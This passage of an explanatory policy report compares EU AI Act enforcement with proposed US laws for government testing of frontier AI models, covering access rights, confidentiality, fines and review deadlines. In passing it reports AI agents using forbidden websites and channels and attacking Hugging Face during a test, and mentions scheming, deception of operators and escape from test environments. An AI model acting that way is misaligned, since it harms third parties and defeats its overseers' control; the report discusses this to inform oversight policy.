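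The Commission can also act before it opens formal proceedings. If it finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market.

### Experts who answer to the Commission

The Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. According to the European Commission, which advertised 60 places, candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent experience and had to be independent of any AI provider. At least four-fifths of members must come from the EU or the countries of the European Free Trade Association, with no more than three from any one of these countries. Members serve renewable two-year terms. They nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

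*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules on conflicts of interest. During their term, members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests, including relevant interests of close relatives, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. Former employees of AI companies can join without a waiting period.

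The Commission applies a further test to experts who evaluate a model on its behalf. It must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such rules can exclude the people with the most useful experience. The panel includes Hjalmar Wijk, who investigated OpenAI's agents for METR in the summer of 2026 under an agreement with the company. Few other people have read so many transcripts of a real incident. If the Commission treated the agreement as a contractual relationship, it would have to consider it before sending him to evaluate an OpenAI model during the following year, but it would not have to reject him.

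The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU or that should count as having systemic risk. Members can prepare one on their own initiative. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), issuing it requires a simple majority of the panel, or 31 votes if all 60 places are filled. *Article 90* then allows the Commission to use its powers but does not require it to.

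Panel members cannot demand anything from a company themselves. A member handling a particular task can ask the Commission to request information if at least a third of the panel agrees, and the AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the office refuses, the panel may have to base an alert on public evidence. Under the rules, members are paid only for tasks the office has requested, so they prepare alerts unpaid.

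The AI Office also needs staff who can run tests. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that the office has established the "structures and competencies" for enforcement, but not how many engineers it has. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported in October that the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Outside experts can do some of this work, but the office still needs people who know what access to demand and can judge the experts' work.

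### What the public learns

Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. Recital 167, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists intellectual property, trade secrets and public security among the interests to protect. Margoni and King (2026) point out that Article 78 still allows disclosures that EU trade-secrets law permits in the public interest.

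Neither the articles on the Commission's powers nor the implementing rules oblige the Commission to publish an evaluation, but the rules give it the final say over what is confidential in a case file. The Commission can require a company that claims secrecy to justify the claim document by document, and may treat the material as not confidential if the company fails to do so. It may also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. It must first warn the company, which has a week to object, and then wait at least another week after issuing a reasoned decision. American agencies can often block a publication by not acting.

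These rules determine what the Commission may release but do not require it to release anything. The panel is more open, since its secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless they would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. It is unclear whether an alert counts as an opinion.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. The Code's safety chapter commits them to having qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. A company is exempt if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one it has already assessed, or if it has searched for evaluators and found none. Signatories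 also promise to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, though they may leave out sensitive commercial information.

Under each of these promises, the company makes the first decision. It chooses the evaluators, judges whether a new model is similar enough to an old one, and edits the summary. The Commission can question those decisions, and the August 2026 requests for information covered external evaluations. But the public cannot tell from a published summary what the company removed.

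### The powers in use since August 2026

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other covered copyright and training data, and went to companies that had neither published the required summary nor joined the office's informal talks. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said more than 30 companies had received requests across the two subjects, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. He would not name them or say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them.

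The letters carried the heading "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. For some other AI products that the office supervises, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a false answer. Article 91, however, requires providers of general-purpose models to answer even a simple request, and Article 101 allows a fine if they do not.

The Commission has also put public pressure on the companies. In September a spokesman said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control, after incidents in which OpenAI's models had used websites and communication channels that internal rules forbade (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). The Commission also said that it was building secure environments to test models itself, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. According to the European Commission, the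 scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies to its August requests, about seven weeks after the earlier of the two dates reported for them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

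As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92, a corrective measure or a fine. It would not have to announce an evaluation, so one may be under way, and four months is a short time for a new enforcement office. But by then UK AISI, which has no legal power over the companies, had published damaging findings about two of them, while the Commission, which can demand their model weights, had published none.

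The AI Office's preferred method partly explains this. It calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and turns to formal powers where dialogue falls short. Talks are quicker than proceedings, and the threat of a formal request gives companies a reason to take them seriously. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. A regulator that wants to keep such talks friendly has some of the same reasons to stay quiet as a tester who fears losing access, even though the law no longer lets companies shut the regulator out.

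The Commission may also come under pressure from outside the EU. President Trump's administration opposes international AI rules, and most of the leading developers are American. Virkkunen has pledged to keep enforcing the Act, but the panel's independence from companies would not stop the Commission from ignoring an alert for diplomatic reasons.

### Trade secrets, stolen weights and delay

Before the implementing rules were final, CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, asked for stronger rights of defence, better protection of "model integrity and security" and more legal certainty.

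The security objection is the hardest to dismiss. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, and every additional person or building with access gives thieves another target. Switching off the logs increases the risk of theft, because they might be a company's only way to discover that a tester's account had been hacked.

The adopted rules address some of the security concerns. The Commission must assess an outside expert's security arrangements before appointment and may end the appointment if they lapse. Experts must keep what they learn secret, and the Commission may switch off only the logs that threaten the evaluation. But the Commission kept the power to demand source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, which the law firm CMS had identified in the draft. Because the Commission sets the conditions of access, it could have its experts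 inspect the weights at the company's own secure site without taking them away. It could also let a third party hold the logs until the evaluation ended, which would preserve evidence of a theft without showing the company the evaluation questions.

Trade secrets are a weaker ground for refusing access, because the confidentiality duty already covers them. Companies have a better case for caution about what happens afterwards, since an expert who has studied one developer's methods may later work for a rival. The rules require lawyers and experts who have seen an unredacted case file to report some new jobs for three years after an investigation. Experts who have examined the model itself have no equivalent waiting or reporting period, only the lasting duty of secrecy.

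Companies that release a new model every few months worry about delay. The Act does not make them wait for approval, so an evaluation need not hold up a launch unless the Commission orders interim measures or restricts the model's sale. Virkkunen has also mentioned guidance for companies on how to evaluate their models and how long to allow. The Commission is more likely than the developer to fall behind, because it must find that its information is insufficient or identify a systemic risk, consult the Board, demand access, run the tests and, before any fine, hear the company's reply. A developer could replace the model before the Commission finished this process.

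## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025

The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses to show it a model. No American agency has that power, but on 29 September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to create it, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would require developers of the largest models to give the Energy Department almost anything it asked for, and would bar them from releasing a model while they refused.

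As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, showed no action since the Senate sent it to the commerce committee on the day it was introduced. But in 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, put nearly the same text into a much larger draft, whose title abbreviates to TRUMP AMERICA AI.

### What a developer must hand over

The bill applies to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes that threshold as deliberately high, so that it covers only frontier models. Developers of these systems would have to take part in a new evaluation programme and, on request, provide whatever materials it needs, such as the code, training data, weights, "interface engine" and detailed information about training and design.

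This is a legal right to deep access, which METR, UK AISI and CAISI all lack. The bill also has no equivalent of the "due regard" exception in the intelligence laws.

However, the duty begins only when the energy secretary asks. Developers need not tell the department that a model exists, so officials can request material only on models they have heard of. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to everyone. Its favourable analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), faults the bill for not requiring disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a model internally. The bill may still cover some internal models, because a company becomes a developer once it takes steps to start a training run, and its duty to answer requests does not depend on a release. But the definition covers a system that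 "was trained" above the threshold, so a company could plausibly refuse requests until a run had passed 10^26 operations.

The bill also defines "adverse AI incidents", which range from loss of control to "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives the people who designed or run it. The department would use the definition to design its tests, but companies would not have to report incidents. Had the bill been law in July 2026, OpenAI could have withheld news of the attack on Hugging Face until somebody asked. Biometric Update quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford University as saying that testing before release is important "but it is not enough". He wants lawmakers to require reports of adverse events as well.

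Another weakness of S. 2938 is that it has no clause that overrides other laws. Training data may include personal information that privacy laws protect, and a developer's lawyers could argue, as the FBI's did in the dispute over inspectors general, that a general right to materials gives way to a specific secrecy law.

The threshold would also be hard to change. The secretary may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution, which normally needs the president's signature. Better methods can make a model more capable without a matching increase in computing power, so a dangerous model could stay below the threshold. The bill also counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system as a developer, so a small firm that retrains a large open-weight model and sells the result might face the same minimum fine as OpenAI.

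### Taking part is enough

The bill forbids a company to release a covered system unless the company takes part in the programme and answers its requests. It does not require approval, although Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that developers would submit information for "testing and approval". A developer that cooperated could release a model that had failed every test, and the department could not order the developer to fix it.

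Testing without the power to block a launch makes some sense. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later rules, and a company has less reason to obstruct a test that cannot stop its launch. Testers without a veto also face less lobbying. But if a bad result has no legal effect, its value depends on who learns of it.

The bill does not define taking part, so the secretary could accept a signed form or decide that a developer is not taking part until the tests are over. The stricter reading would turn the bar on release into an approval process without another vote in Congress. In *Review*, a post on a blog about chemical-plant security, Coyle (2025) accepts that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight of developers, but argues that compulsory disclosure backed by a fine amounts to regulation in practice and would certainly grow into formal oversight.

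The bill's timing also has gaps. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, while the duty to join it has no start date and would presumably apply from the day the bill became law. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the text does not end the bar on release at the same time. A court would probably hold that nobody can break a duty to join a programme that doesn't exist, though the bill could have said so.

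### Who would learn the results

The department would give each developer a formal report on the risks it found. Within 360 days, it would also send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, including a summary and analysis of the test results, and it would update the plan at least once a year. The bill requires no public reporting, not even a list of the models tested, and the tests would be classified.

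The bill's sponsors described it differently. In FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, Hawley says the testing would leave "Congress and the American people" better informed, and Blumenthal says the bill would provide the public with necessary information. The bill contains no clause that would fulfill either promise.

Classifying evaluation results could be worse than saying nothing publicly about the evaluation. A developer might truthfully advertise that it had completed the federal evaluation, while the law barred anyone who knew the result from correcting the impression that the model had done well. This resembles the arrangement Richard Olney described in 1892, when he told a railway president that a nominal regulator could be useful. Classification might also hinder the developer's own engineers, because those without clearances could not read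 the classified parts of a report on their own model.

The annual plan could make some of this oversight public, since the bill does not require the plan to be secret. Congress could apply the privacy board's rule on unclassified reports to the plan. It could also require the department to publish the name of each model it tested, the test dates and whether the developer had answered every request, none of which would help an attacker.

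### Experts without a budget

The programme would have to attack models using red teams (testers who play the attacker) whose expertise at least matches that of "sophisticated malicious actors". As Coyle points out, the bill provides no new money for this. The Energy Department would have to take staff and funds from other work.

The bill does not require anyone on the programme's staff to understand machine learning. It sets no special pay and has no conflict-of-interest rule like the EU's ban on panel members working for a provider. Independent outside assessors would take part only "to the extent feasible", and their work would be classified too. A secretary who found them inconvenient could call their participation infeasible, and they could not publicly disagree. The bill also calls for "blind" evaluations without explaining the term. If it means that assessors do not know whose model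 they are testing, blinding would at least make it harder to favour a particular company.

The act gives all the powers to the secretary, a cabinet member whom the president can dismiss at will, and does not create a director with a fixed term. The White House could tell the programme to publish nothing, as it told CAISI, without breaking this law.

The seven-year limit would force Congress to decide whether the tests had been worthwhile, but specialists may hesitate to leave well-paid jobs for a temporary office. Developers who dislike the programme would also know when to lobby against it.

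### What a million dollars a day would do

A developer that refuses a request, or releases a model while refusing, would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. Biometric Update judged the sum high enough to hurt even the largest companies and discourage them from treating it as a business expense.

The arithmetic suggests otherwise. An unconfirmed press report in September 2026 put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. Taking $70 billion as the figure,

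$70 billion / 365 ≈ $192 million a day,

and $1 million is about 0.5 per cent of that. If the company defied the department for all seven years at the minimum rate, it would pay about $2.6 billion, or roughly 13 days' revenue. The EU's cap of 3 per cent of annual turnover would come to $2.1 billion for the same company. The American minimum would need almost six years to add up to that.

The company would weigh the fine against the gain from defiance. If launching a new model without delay raised revenue by a hypothetical 5 per cent, the gain would be $9.6 million a day. A company that expected a long argument with the department could then pay the minimum fine and keep most of the gain.

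A start-up with $100 million in annual revenue takes in about $274,000 a day, so the same fine would be more than three and a half times its daily revenue. The minimum therefore burdens small developers most and has little effect on the companies with the most capable models. A minimum of 5 per cent of daily revenue would be $9.6 million for the larger company and about $13,700 for the start-up. MIRI values the bill partly as a precedent for imposing costs on developers, "even small ones".

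The $1 million fine is a minimum. A court could go higher, but the bill gives it no criteria for doing so and does not make clear whether the fine is civil or criminal. The bill also names no official to pursue the fine and provides for no injunction. Another part of Blackburn's draft would let the attorney general go to court to stop a foreign developer from selling AI products without an American agent to receive legal papers. But the title that the draft copies from S. 2938 gives nobody an express power to go to court to stop the release of a model whose developer had refused all testing.

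Something else would therefore have to enforce the bar on release. The Justice Department might seek an injunction, which judges sometimes grant the government without express authority, but a developer would contest it. Market pressure may be stronger. Large customers, insurers and investors are wary of a product that is illegal to sell, and a company preparing to list its shares would have to explain its noncompliance. But they can react only if they know that the company has refused, and the bill does not provide for informing them. Publishing a list of compliant developers might do more to enforce the bar than the fine.

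None of these pressures works well against an open-weight release. Once a developer has posted the weights online, an injunction comes too late because copies have already spread widely.

### Weights in government hands

A department that collected weights from every leading developer would hold several rival companies' most valuable models in one place. That would be a more attractive target than the collection of model details that worried the Congressional Research Service, and the bill sets no security standard for protecting the weights. Even the NSA, whose job includes protecting secrets, failed to stop Edward Snowden from taking its documents.

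The department need not take copies of a model's weights. The bill lists weights among the things a request "may include", so the secretary could have testers examine them on the developer's premises, as the Commission's rules in Europe would also permit. But this practice would not bind the next secretary. Congress could require the department to meet a published security standard before it moves any weights, and to inform the developer promptly of a breach.

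Coyle objects that nothing in the bill stops the department from sharing what it receives, either on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act. He is right about the bill but overlooks other laws. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, and a separate criminal statute forbids federal employees from disclosing trade secrets without legal authority. But neither law clearly stops the department from passing material to another agency for a different purpose, so an express limit would be most useful there.

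The programme must also draft options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". This would give companies another reason to worry, because a developer asked for its weights would be giving them to the office working out how the government might take the company over. MIRI admires the senators' seriousness on this point, but the clause seems likely to make every request harder to enforce, and a different office could do the drafting.

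### Constitutional objections

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because the hotels could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. S. 2938 has much the same structure, because the fine starts to accrue after the secretary makes a request. A start-up that spent 60 days disputing a request in court could owe at least $60 million if it lost.

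The government could reply that courts allow surprise inspections in a few closely regulated trades, such as selling firearms, but it would be hard to place frontier AI among them when federal law has hardly regulated it. A better reply is that the government can require disclosure as a condition of selling a risky product, much as it requires drug companies to submit their trial data. This argument is weaker for a model that the company never intends to release.

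Congress could remove most of the problem by letting a developer ask a judge, within a week or two, to narrow or cancel a request, with no fines until the judge rules. This would delay the department somewhat, but it would also let the department obtain a court order, which the bill does not now provide for. A developer could not defy that order just by paying half a per cent of its revenue.

The First Amendment objection is that the government may not force people to speak, and a detailed written account of a training run is arguably speech. Reason described free-speech protection for AI companies as legally ambiguous, with cases over chatbots and suicide still in the courts. The objection looks weak against a confidential report to an agency, since companies routinely file compulsory reports with the government. It would be stronger if Congress made developers publish warnings about their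 own models, although courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require plain facts about a product. The Energy Department could avoid most of the difficulty by writing a public summary itself, because the speech would then be the government's own.

Delay is a concern with this bill, as it is in Europe. The bill does not make companies wait for a result, but it sets no deadline for the department and does not define the duty to take part, so a slow official could hold up a launch. Even the voluntary reviews under the 2026 executive order have a 30-day limit. A compulsory programme has a greater need for a limit, perhaps with a rule that the developer may go ahead if the tests overrun. But without a budget for testers, overruns could become normal, and under that rule the programme would then lose most of its pre-release value.

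### Why the Energy Department

The Department of Energy's laboratories make it a plausible place to test AI. Sandia and Los Alamos design nuclear weapons, so they already have cleared scientists and secure buildings. According to the Office of Senator Luján, the New Mexico Democrat consulted both laboratories while writing a different testing bill and argued that the department's technical expertise and its access to computing and data would make practical assessments of AI possible.

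Having its own computing matters most for the overseer's independence. The investigators who examined OpenAI's agents had to rely on the company's computing. The Energy Department runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, according to Biometric Update. If it ran a model on its own machines, it could choose the questions, the tools and the length of the test without showing them to the developer. The bill has no explicit provision letting the department set the terms, but a right to the weights and a place to run them would nearly guarantee that it could.

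Biometric Update expects both industry and civil-liberties groups to question the choice of an energy agency over a new independent commission. Weapons laboratories are used to secrecy, which makes voluntary publication even less likely. They are also poorly suited to judging some of the adverse incidents the bill lists, such as damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market, because physicists have no special expertise in these areas.

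The energy secretary might not be neutral either, because the department would be testing the products of an industry that the president wants it to supply with power. FedScoop contrasted the bill with the administration's AI Action Plan, which put removing barriers to AI ahead of safety and aimed to speed up data-centre permits and expand the energy supply.

### Other Senate bills on testing

S. 2938 stands out among the Senate proposals of its time because it is compulsory and the government does the testing.

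| Proposal | Compulsory for developers? | Who examines the system |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, S. 5616 (2024) | Yes | A new office in the Commerce Department |
| TEST AI Act, S. 1633 (2025) | No | NIST and the Energy Department |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act, S. 2164 (2025) | Yes | The companies, under Federal Trade Commission rules |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 (2025) | Yes | The Energy Department |
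| Blackburn's draft, Title VI (2026) | Yes | The Energy Department |
| Blackburn's draft, Title IX, Subtitle A (2026) | No | Standards bodies and test facilities, including CAISI |

The *TEST AI Act of 2025*, which Luján introduced in May with Blackburn and three other senators, would have NIST and the Energy Department build facilities for testing AI systems that federal agencies use. In the announcement from the Office of Senator Risch (2025), Luján presented it as a way to draw on the talent of the national laboratories. The bill puts no duty on developers. A working group of up to ten people, some of them from private companies, would write a strategy for measuring qualities such as reliability, security and bias, and the Commerce Department would have to publish it online. The Risk Evaluation Act, which is compulsory, does not require the government to publish anything.

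The Algorithmic Accountability Act, by contrast, directs the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments of automated decision systems, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list. This requirement obliges companies to study their own products but gives government testers no access to the models.

The bill most similar to S. 2938 is the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced in December 2024, during the previous Congress. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The Office of Senator Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* describes it as covering only extreme threats from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber attacks, a much shorter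 list than the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

Romney's bill was better on expertise. It required the Commerce Department's new review office to have staff with technical knowledge of AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. An under secretary confirmed by the Senate would run the office. The office could hire, pay and dismiss up to 50 employees outside the usual civil service rules, so the people it could recruit most easily would also have been the easiest to remove. The bill's table of contents lists sections on developers' cybersecurity, penalties and funding. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, two weeks after it was introduced, and Romney left the Senate. Nobody appears to have reintroduced it in 2025.

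Blackburn therefore had a choice of models, and Title VI of her draft follows S. 2938 almost word for word. It has the same threshold, $1 million minimum and seven-year limit and, like S. 2938, includes no funding or public summary. Title IX provides for "voluntary" standards and test facilities, with a section on CAISI. By then Congress had other plans to consider, including a bipartisan House draft that Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced in June.

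Title VIII of Blackburn's draft shows that Congress can write a firm right of access. It requires yearly independent audits of "high-risk" AI systems for political bias. Providers would have to open all relevant networks and systems to the auditor, disclose every relevant fact and misrepresent none. Title VI places none of these requirements on a developer whose model might escape its control.

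## Bills of 2026 for government review before release

S. 2938 would let a developer release a model that had failed every federal test, as long as the developer had taken part in the testing. In the second half of 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, several members of Congress proposed giving the government a say over release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would have the NSA examine models and would generally bar a developer from releasing one until it had followed the NSA's recommendations.

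Gottheimer was the senior Democrat on the House intelligence subcommittee that covers the NSA. On the day in June when President Trump signed his executive order on voluntary review, Gottheimer called the order a step in the right direction but said its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*).

### What the bill would require

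According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Before first releasing a covered model or deploying a substantially modified version, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

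The review would last 30 days, and the NSA could extend it by another 30. The developer could release the model once it had carried out the NSA's recommendations, or if the government did not finish the review in time.

Keeping a model off the market is a stronger sanction than S. 2938's daily fine. But MeriTalk mentions no fine for a developer that releases a blocked model anyway, so the government might have to ask a court for an injunction. The sanction also has little effect on a model that the company never plans to sell. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any prelaunch review would have been due. The bill could cover such models only if "deployment" included a company's own use.

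When Gottheimer announced the bill in September, New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* described the NSA's access as "full". Full access could mean getting the model's weights and a version without safeguards, or it could mean only unlimited queries. The European Commission's implementing rules list what officials may ask for, and the Commerce Department would need a similar list to prevent a dispute over every model.

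Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The NSA has cleared specialists in computer security and does not need the companies' goodwill. But it also has an interest in the models, because it breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, and a model that finds unknown flaws in software would be useful to it. The agency might therefore treat the developer leniently, as a valued supplier, or press for restrictions that keep the capability from others.

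### One model's route to release

If the bill were law and the clock started when the NSA received a model, the release date of a model that a developer handed over on 1 March 2028 would depend on what the NSA did next.

| What the NSA does | Earliest release |
|---|---|
| Finishes on 20 March and recommends stronger filters, which the developer adds in two weeks | 3 April |
| Extends the review and has not finished by 30 April | 1 May |
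| Extends the review, finishes on 30 April and recommends retraining. The developer retrains the model by 1 June, and the NSA takes another 60 days over the new version | 31 July |

The same serious fault could put a model in either of the last two rows. If the NSA reports the fault on 30 April, customers get a repaired model at the end of July. If the NSA needs one more day, the developer may sell the faulty model on 1 May. A careful company might repair the fault anyway, but the bill would not require it to.

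The 31 July date is based on the assumption that retraining counts as a substantial modification. If minor changes also counted, a developer that updated its model every month would always be under review. If hardly any changes counted, a developer could submit a model with modest abilities and add dangerous ones after the review.

### How the deadline changes behaviour

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined a similar rule in a legislative blueprint that OpenAI published in June. Under the blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release its model if CAISI ran late. Khan concluded that the requirement would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. The NSA would lose more than CAISI by running late, because its recommendations would normally bind the developer.

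A small team could quickly fall behind. Suppose, for illustration, that the NSA has ten testers and that a thorough review of one model takes 200 working days of testers' time. The team needs four weeks per model, so it just meets the first deadline. If three companies submit models on the same day, the reviews take 12 weeks, or 84 days, but the bill allows only 60. The team can finish two models and leave the third unreviewed, or do about 70 per cent of the necessary work on each.

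A reviewer in that position would soon learn to extend every review, since the agency loses nothing by doing so. It would also have reason to send general recommendations early, such as closer monitoring of users, because a recommendation binds the developer only if it arrives on time, however vague or precise it is.

Under this bill, a reviewer that wants to please the industry can approve a model by letting the deadline pass, and nobody has to sign the approval. Officials have kept the surveillance court's 2026 ruling secret by not acting, and they could let a dangerous model be released in the same way. Congress could require the NSA's director to sign a notice each time a review lapsed and send it to the intelligence committees, much as the CIA's director must explain a decision to stop an inspector general's inquiry.

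The developer can also cause the delay. It might hand over the model on the first day and the training records on the thirty-fifth, leaving the testers 25 days to use them. Whether this pays depends on how soon the developer wants to sell. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a completed review will require a repair lasting six weeks. A developer that delivers everything promptly and gets its review in 30 days can expect

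0.4 × 42 ≈ 17 days

of further delay. If late records force an extension and leave the NSA only an even chance of finishing, the expected delay for repairs falls to

0.5 × 0.4 × 42 ≈ 8 days.

But the review also ends 30 days later, so stalling delays the developer by about three weeks overall. Stalling helps the developer only if preparing the launch would have taken up at least 22 of those 30 days anyway. A developer could arrange that by submitting the model well before it was ready for customers.

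American merger law addresses a similar problem. Companies planning a large merger usually wait 30 days while the government reviews it. If officials ask for more documents, the next waiting period begins only after the companies have substantially complied. Under the same rule, developers would not gain by delivering documents late, but the NSA could delay a launch by asking for one more file. To limit such delays, a judge could decide within a few days whether the developer had supplied enough.

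Having enough testers would help most, but outsiders could not easily check whether the NSA had them, because its budget is secret. In November Gottheimer publicly pressed for more money and staff for CISA, which would not conduct these reviews.

### What Congress and the public would learn

Neither news report mentions a public summary of the NSA's findings. The agency would probably classify most of them, since the executive order already makes its standard tests secret. The public would see the Commerce Department's regulations. Agencies normally have to publish a draft and consider comments on it, which is more than the White House allowed for its voluntary framework. However, the law exempts military and foreign affairs functions from this requirement.

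After that, the public would mainly see models go on sale. A buyer could infer from a sale that the NSA had found nothing wrong, that the developer had made the recommended repairs, or that the deadline had passed. An advertisement could blur these very different assurances, as it could under S. 2938. The brief public notice suggested for that bill would help here too if it also recorded whether the NSA had finished its review.

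Congress would be better placed, at least in part. The House sent the bill to its Intelligence Committee and its Energy and Commerce Committee. Existing law entitles the intelligence committees to ask the NSA for material about its intelligence activities, but the agency could argue that testing an American company's product is not an intelligence activity. The Energy and Commerce Committee lacks even that right. A sentence in the bill requiring regular reports to both committees would settle the question, though ordinary members of the Intelligence Committee would still depend on aides its leaders chose.

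### The Senate's competing plans

Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile working on their own Senate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters account based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. According to this account, the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. As of 14 September the negotiators had not published a text.

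Gottheimer's bill makes the developer wait until the NSA finishes or runs out of time. If officials had only a power to block, the developer could release the model at once unless they acted first, so a slow or reluctant government would have even less effect. Much would therefore depend on whether the senators also required testing. According to Stan, the main dispute is over who does the testing. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models, while Cruz later spoke of a role for "independent judges" of AI safety.

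The court challenge could be a useful check on the government if the judge could understand secret test results. The surveillance court's panel of cleared advisers is a model for this, and in these challenges the judge would also hear the developer's side.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks. On 7 October she released a six-point framework without legislative text. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set standards for frontier models, including open-source ones, and the government and outside groups would test the models continuously. A committee aide suggested that government specialists might test whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside testers might be better at finding out whether agents deceive their operators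 or escape a test environment.

Continuous testing has an advantage over Gottheimer's review because examiners who follow a model over time don't have to finish by a single deadline. Cantwell's plan is also the clearest about what the public would be told. Developers would have to disclose potential risks and what they were doing about them, and report safety incidents. But developers would write their own disclosures, and the framework does not settle the penalties for poor ones.

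Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the Democratic vice chairman of the intelligence committee, proposed a SAFE AI Act in July as part of a wider AI plan. The law firm Crowell & Moring's outlook, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), describes a process led by NIST to test and verify models. The act would also prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. Without an exemption, this ban could also hamper testers, who use such software.

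Cantwell and Warner both rely on NIST, whose testing centre the White House instructed to stop publishing. Cantwell earlier co-sponsored a bill by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that would write the centre into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. This would make the centre harder to abolish, but would not protect its reports unless the law also required it to publish them.

Other proposals rely less on government testers or give officials more power. The FRONTIER Act would use licensed private assessors, while Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block or reverse a release.

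### Whether voluntary review is enough

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders, asking the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026), and the other signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They also called for closer examination of models before companies used them internally, which a review tied to public release would miss. They argued that federal law should be a minimum that states could exceed, whereas the Senate negotiators planned to override state laws.

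The signatories objected that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". This problem of access by consent explains why the letter focuses on the companies. They did not address what would happen if the government's own testers came under political pressure, and they asked for "transparent" evaluations without proposing who should publish the results.

Ten House members from both parties made a similar complaint in a letter to House leaders. According to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*, they pointed out that OpenAI had not noticed its agents' attack for a week. OpenAI could not have voluntarily reported the attack during that time.

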